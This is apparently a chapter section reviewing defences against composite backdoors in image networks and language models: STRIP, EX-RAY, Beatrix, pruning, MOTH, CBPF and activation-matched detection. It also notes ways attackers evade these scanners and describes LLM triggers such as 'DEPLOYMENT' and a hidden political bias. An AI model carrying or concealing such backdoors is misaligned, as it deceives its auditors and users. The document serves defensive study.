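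STRIP is an image filter that blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's answer, while the answer for an ordinary image should change. Huang and colleagues applied STRIP to LLaMA-7B, using the red patch and the word "perhaps" as the trigger. They blended each picture with 100 others and left the question unchanged. They tested 100 clean and 100 triggered examples. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of the clean examples, STRIP detected fewer than 30% of the triggered ones.

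Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of telling clean examples from triggered ones to the question, which can keep the answer the same even when the picture changes. If the question is about the weather, for example, the model may keep answering "sunny" after someone blends in a picture with no visible weather. Clean examples then look as stable as triggered ones. The AND condition could also contribute. Blending may make the red patch too faint for the model to detect, and the word alone should not activate the backdoor, so the answers to triggered examples would vary too. Huang and colleagues could separate these effects by keeping the patch at full strength while blending the rest of the picture.

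## Defences that detect or remove composite backdoors

Neural Cleanse and ABS failed on composite backdoors because they look for one small trigger. A defender can instead test combinations directly, allow for larger triggers, or watch how the network processes each input. Lin and colleagues tried testing combinations against their own attack.

### Mixing pairs of classes

Their method needs a small set of labelled test images and the mixer that the attacker used. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

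1. Join two randomly chosen images with the mixer, record the network's answer, and repeat this many times.
2. For each class, calculate how often the network gives each answer when one of the two images comes from that class.
3. Look for two classes that both produce the same third answer unusually often. In the backdoored network, airplanes and cars both produced "bird".
4. Combine the differences in frequency into a score for the whole network.

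A threshold on this score separated four clean networks from six backdoored ones. With the full validation set, the method also detected every backdoored CIFAR-10 network from the experiments on training data and layer retraining, including one whose backdoor succeeded only 22.5% of the time.

The method benefits from leakage but doesn't need it on CIFAR-10, because one in ten of an airplane's random partners is a car. In the face network, which has 1,283 people, a key person's random partner is the other key person only 0.08% of the time, and a random mix would contain both about once in 823,000 pictures. With leakage, one key person next to a stranger would sometimes produce the target's name, and the defender would notice much sooner. An attacker who reduced leakage with negative samples would therefore make this test much slower on networks with many classes.

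Lin and colleagues could not run the test on the face network, where it needed more than 11 hours. The test also mixes only two classes at a time, so it can reveal leakage from a three-key trigger but never the full trigger.

A more serious limit is that the defender needs the right mixer, but someone who receives a finished network doesn't know how the attacker combined the images. The scores were high when the defender cut the images the same way as the attacker, and low when the defender cut them diagonally. This difference also suggests that the CIFAR-10 backdoor depended partly on how the two objects were cut and arranged, not only on the presence of an airplane and a car.

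### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

A scanner can look for large triggers if its user raises the size limit, but it then reports triggers in clean networks too. A big enough patch of dog features will make even a clean network classify almost any picture as a dog. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, measured this by running ABS on 552 clean networks from TrojAI, a public competition in backdoor detection. When they allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the networks.

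EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has recovered and checks whether it consists of the target class's ordinary features. Suppose the trigger makes the network classify pictures of ships as "bird". EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes ships from birds. It represents this set as a mask, which gives each feature in one hidden layer a value between 0 and 1. Copying the masked features from a bird picture into a ship picture must change the network's answer to "bird", and copying them in the other direction must change it to "ship". EX-RAY then computes a second mask in the same way, using ship pictures with and without the recovered trigger.

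If the trigger is natural, the two masks should mostly agree. EX-RAY measures this as

overlap = sum of min(M₁, M₂) / the smaller of the two masks' sums,

where M₁ and M₂ are the two masks and the minimum is taken feature by feature. Here is an invented example with four features:

| Feature | M₁: ship against bird | M₂: natural trigger | M₂: planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
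| beak | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wing | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| wheel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Overlap with M₁** | – | 1.8/1.8 = 100% | 0.5/2 = 25% |

A trigger with a high overlap counts as natural. EX-RAY also swaps the roles of the two masks and treats the trigger as natural if each mask can still change the answers in more than 80% of cases. If every recovered trigger counts as natural, EX-RAY classifies the network as clean.

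Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the original class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean network, the masks from one-way copying shared a single feature, while those from two-way copying overlapped heavily.

To test composite backdoors, Liu and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks with the attack of Lin and colleagues and added 20 clean ones. They raised ABS's limit to 600 pixels, more than half of the image:

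| Scanner | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 5 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 84% |

ABS flagged every network in the first row, so that result alone is little evidence that it can tell backdoored networks from the others. But EX-RAY kept all five backdoored networks flagged and cleared most of the others, so the patterns ABS recovered from the two groups differed. One pattern for "bird" contained car features such as wheels. ABS had earlier missed the same kind of backdoor with its usual settings, so that failure was at least partly due to the size limit.

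Liu and colleagues mention no airplane features in that pattern. If it had none, the search triggered the backdoor with car features alone, either because the backdoor already responded to ordinary car features or because the search exaggerated them until they were enough. The first explanation is plausible because the composite attack used no negative samples. Repeating the test on a backdoor trained with negative samples would be useful, since the search might find such a backdoor much harder to trigger.

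Five backdoored networks are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and four false alarms among 20 clean networks is a high rate for routine use. If one network in 100 had a backdoor and these rates held, a user would get about 20 false alarms for every real detection. EX-RAY can also dismiss real backdoors. In a larger TrojAI test with patch triggers, it reduced false alarms from 218 to 19 among the 552 clean networks, but wrongly labelled as clean 56 of the 254 backdoored networks that ABS had found. In one such case, the trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in whether they had a red or a white border. An attacker could exploit this by choosing keys that resemble the target class.

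Two of EX-RAY's developers also helped develop the original composite attack, so this isn't an independent test. The team later published *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), named after the technique of comparing features in both directions.

### Checking how features occur together

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, proposed a method that doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Beatrix checks whether an input's internal activations look normal for the class that the network has predicted. (The lead author is Wanlun Ma. Hua Ma led the study of triggers that combine a white square with a smile.)

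A convolutional layer in an image network produces a set of channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. Beatrix multiplies the activations of every pair of channels position by position and adds up the products. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix. In symbols,

G = vvᵀ,

where v has one row per channel and one column per position.

The Gram matrix can distinguish images that have the same average activations. Suppose two channels cover two positions. In one image, both channels have the activations (2, 0), so their entry in the matrix is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. In another image, the first channel has (2, 0) and the second has (0, 2), so the entry is 0. Each channel averages 1 in both images, but the features appear at the same place only in the first image. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices from activations raised to higher powers,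 which gives more weight to the strongest activations.

The defender needs access to the network's activations and a few clean images of each class (Wanlun Ma and colleagues used 30). For each entry in the matrix, Beatrix records the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation, the measure of spread that Neural Cleanse also uses. An entry counts as abnormal if it differs from the median by more than ten times this deviation. Beatrix averages the sizes of these abnormalities and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the defender sets the threshold so that 95% of clean images score below it.

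A composite trigger might not help an attacker evade Beatrix, which compares an input's activations with those of real examples of the target class. A picture of an airplane and a car still activates the network's airplane and car features, even when the backdoor makes the network classify it as a bird. Those activations are unusual for pictures of birds, even though the composite attack avoids creating a strong new feature for ABS to find.

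On CIFAR-10 with the airplane-and-car trigger, Beatrix detected 92.11% of triggered images at a 5% false alarm rate. The area under the curve was 96.88%, which means a random triggered image scored higher than a random clean one about 97% of the time. Beatrix also collects the inputs it flags and tests whether the images assigned to each class form two distinct groups. This test correctly identified "bird" as the only target label.

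Hua Ma and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits, with half a 0 and half a 1 as the trigger and "2" as the target label. Beatrix identified the target label and detected 87.3% of triggered images at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The two studies share an author, Minhui Xue, so the second is not fully independent. The backdoored network also had an unusually low clean accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for another backdoored digit network in the same study, so a customer would probably have rejected it before running any scanner.

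An attacker who controls the training can try to evade Beatrix by making the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of the target class. Wanlun Ma and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty for differences between the two. They tested a backdoor whose trigger varied from image to image, not a composite one. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty reduced detection from 97.6% to 83.3% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%, so an attacker could weaken the defence somewhat before the loss of accuracy became obvious. A stronger penalty reduced detection to 40.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%.

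### A small patch that needs a second feature

These results contradict the broad claim that composite backdoors evade detection, at least when the keys are classes that the network recognises. Hua Ma and colleagues also tested their own composite trigger, a white square plus a common feature such as rain or eyeglasses. Most defences, including Beatrix, failed against it.

The tests used digits and traffic signs in two settings. When the attacker could only supply data, Beatrix failed to identify the target label in all tests on digits and 82% of tests on traffic signs. When the attacker controlled the training, it missed 87.3% of individual triggered digits and 71.4% of triggered signs. The same figure, 87.3%, also appears in the study as the share of composite triggers that Beatrix caught. This may be a coincidence, but it makes the comparison less certain. Results for faces are harder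 to interpret because Beatrix had only five clean images per class and needs at least eight.

Hua Ma and colleagues say Beatrix fails because it relies on statistics for each class, while their trigger depends on a feature that any class can have. This explanation seems incomplete because a rainy stop sign with a white square still differs from real examples of the target sign, which are what Beatrix compares it with. Ma's team didn't test Beatrix on the same networks with a backdoor triggered by the square alone, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to requiring a second feature.

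The same attack gives a better test of Neural Cleanse than the original composite backdoors did. Those triggers filled the whole image, so their size could explain why Neural Cleanse missed them. Here, the visible patch was a small white square, which Neural Cleanse should be good at finding, and the training included negative samples. Neural Cleanse still missed every backdoored network, with average anomaly indices between 1.55 and 1.72. A composite backdoor can therefore evade Neural Cleanse even when one of its required features is small, because Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on nearly all images, and the square has no effect on a sign without rain.

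The image-blending filter STRIP also failed, because the square alone doesn't determine the network's output. At false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, it missed at least 99.5% of the triggered traffic signs.

MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large lead over the others in the network's logits, did better at first, detecting seven of ten backdoored networks. Hua Ma and colleagues then trained ten more with the attack success rate held to about 90%, a reduction of only a few percentage points, and MM-BD detected none of them.

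### Removing the backdoor from a finished network

A defender who suspects that a network has a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Hua Ma and colleagues tested three such methods on the traffic-sign network whose trigger combines the square and rain.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, because they may be reserved for the backdoor, and then retrains the network on clean data. The attack success rate began to fall only after the defenders had removed almost 90% of the neurons in a fully connected layer, and by then accuracy was poor. They also tried pruning with only rain-free images, which should make it easier to remove neurons that respond to rain. After they removed 95% of the neurons, the attack still succeeded 86.1% of the time, and clean accuracy had fallen to 79.2%.

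Pruning is predictably weak when a key is an ordinary feature, such as rain. The network must process rainy pictures correctly, so the neurons that detect rain are active on clean data. A gate that shares neurons with ordinary computations would be hard to remove for the same reason.

Neural attention distillation trains a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns. The backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time when the defence used 5% of the clean data, and 91 to 93% of the time when it used all of it. Using all the clean data took about half as long as training a new network from scratch.

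MOTH reconstructs a trigger for pairs of classes and retrains the network so that it takes a larger change to turn one class into another. The results varied widely:

| Task and attacker | Attack success after MOTH | Clean accuracy after MOTH |
|---|---|---|
| digits, data only | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| digits, controls training | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| traffic signs, data only | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| traffic signs, controls training | 0% | 47.4% |
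| faces, data only | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| faces, controls training | 48.6% | 85.2% |

MOTH removed the backdoor completely in only one case, and that network then misclassified more than half of the clean signs. However, Hua Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which MOTH defeated composite backdoors whose keys are classes. MOTH looks for changes between two particular classes, so pictures of airplanes may already supply one key. When the keys are a white square and rain, the pictures supply one only if they happen to contain rain.

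### Using a second trigger to filter the training data

Xia, Hong and Wang (2024), in *CBPF*, turned the composite attack into a defence. They assume that the defender trains the network but has received a poisoned dataset. The defender adds a harmless trigger of their own and teaches a temporary network to give different answers depending on whether the attacker's trigger is also present:

| Attacker's trigger | Defender's trigger | Answer the temporary network should give |
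|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | the correct label |
| present | absent | the attacker's target label |
| absent | present | a new "clean" class |
| present | present | a new "poisoned" class |

The defender first needs a few examples that are probably poisoned and a few that are probably clean. Xia and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the data, because networks tend to learn backdoors early. They measure the gap between the network's two largest outputs for each image, and treat the 3% of images with the largest gaps as poisoned and the 1% with the smallest gaps as clean. The defender adds their own trigger to both groups, gives each group one of the two new labels, and trains the temporary network on the whole dataset.

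Next, the defender adds the same trigger to every training image and discards those that the temporary network classifies as "poisoned". The defender then trains the final network only on the images classified as "clean".

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method caught about 99.9% of the poisoned images and discarded about 0.03% of the clean ones. The final networks had an average clean accuracy of 93.39%, and the attacks succeeded 1.62% of the time. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it discarded more of the clean images, about 2% to 7% depending on the attack.

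The examples in the third row of the table, which contain only the defender's trigger, work like negative samples. When Xia and colleagues left them out, the filter still caught nearly all the poisoned images, but it wrongly discarded 46.5% of the clean images for one attack and close to 20% for two others. The network had learned to respond to the defender's trigger alone, just as the question-answering models of Walmer and colleagues responded to one key when they were trained with full triggers only.

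Despite its name, CBPF (Composite Backdoor Poison Filtering) was not tested on a composite attack. Each of the six attacks used a single pattern, such as a patch, a blended image or a distortion. The first step could have trouble with a picture of an airplane and a car, because both classes tend to have large logits. If the gap between the two largest outputs is small, the defender might even put that picture in the "clean" group.

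Xia and colleagues note that the method also works less well when fewer than 3% of the images are poisoned, because the "poisoned" group then includes clean images. In Lin and colleagues' face experiment, poisoned images made up only 0.08% of the data. Even if the first step ranked them all at the top, about 97% of the "poisoned" group would be clean.

### Comparing a language model with a clean copy

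Language models have too many possible word combinations to test one by one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this search by comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree on ordinary prompts but disagree when the trigger is present, because the public model was not trained to reproduce the hidden computation.

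They measured this disagreement at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes its reply. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. An auditor would look for clues to the trigger in the groups with the most disagreement. Each group's score is the number of standard deviations by which its disagreement exceeds the average for harmless prompts, and a score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%.

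Haselhorst and colleagues describe one of their backdoors as conjunctive. The model favours economic redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Another backdoor also requires two features together, although they don't call it conjunctive. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books, so the trigger combines the subject with an obsessive tone.

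They trained both with near misses, which resemble the trigger but should get a normal reply. These are the results for the two backdoors, along with a single-trigger one from another team:

| Backdoor | Score with the full trigger | Score for near misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| federal affiliation and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Harry Potter and obsessive tone | 204.3 | 3.7 | 200.6 |
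| the marker "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The method detected all eight backdoors in this part of the study. The federal-affiliation backdoor had the lowest trigger score and the smallest difference from near misses, while the Harry Potter backdoor had the largest difference. These results don't clearly show that conjunctions are harder to detect. The subject of the trigger, or how strongly the trigger changes the reply, could matter more than the number of keys.

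Partial triggers also had a detectable effect inside the model even when they didn't change its output. In the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books without the obsessive tone scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, although the backdoor's measured false activation rate was zero. A model that responds only to a combination of keys still has to detect each key, so a defender may be able to find the keys separately before trying them together. However, the training data included near misses, so some of the difference may come from the extra training on those subjects.

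An auditor would still have to work out the complete trigger from these clues. For the federal-affiliation backdoor, the ten highest-scoring groups were only moderately informative. Their ranking scored 0.32, where 1 means that the most relevant groups are all at the top, compared with about 0.02 for a random order and 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor. The researchers also chose a few of the test groups for being close to a trigger, and a defender with different prompts might not have such groups.

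Triggers without a meaningful subject are harder to find in this way. If the key is an arbitrary string, prompts on similar topics don't help the defender find it. The composite attack of Huang and colleagues is an intermediate case, because words such as "instantly" and "frankly" have meanings but are not the prompt's subject. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this attack. Such common words would probably appear separately in the 10,000 ordinary prompts, so the public model could learn to copy the suspect's response to each word alone. The full trigger might still stand out, but only if the defender put both words in the right places in the same test prompt.

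In a test using the Harry Potter backdoor, the attacker knew about the defence and penalised differences between the backdoored model and the public one during training. This made the backdoor harder to detect but much less effective. Even the weakest penalty reduced its success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to ninth or 31st, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. With the strongest penalty, the group fell as low as 86th, but that backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

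### Extracting memorised poison

Another 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to recover the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues describe prompting a language model to reproduce poisoned examples it memorised during training, then testing pieces of that text by their effects on the model's outputs and attention patterns. Like activation matching, the scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's intended output.

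This approach could suit composite triggers because a memorised example of the full trigger contains every key. The scanner would not have to find the keys one at a time or rely on gradients while the backdoor is inactive. However, the model might instead reproduce a negative sample with only one key, which would not activate the backdoor when tested.

The approach also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Activation matching strengthened that evidence, so the two methods may work better together. The researchers report no direct comparison of single-key and composite triggers for this scanner.
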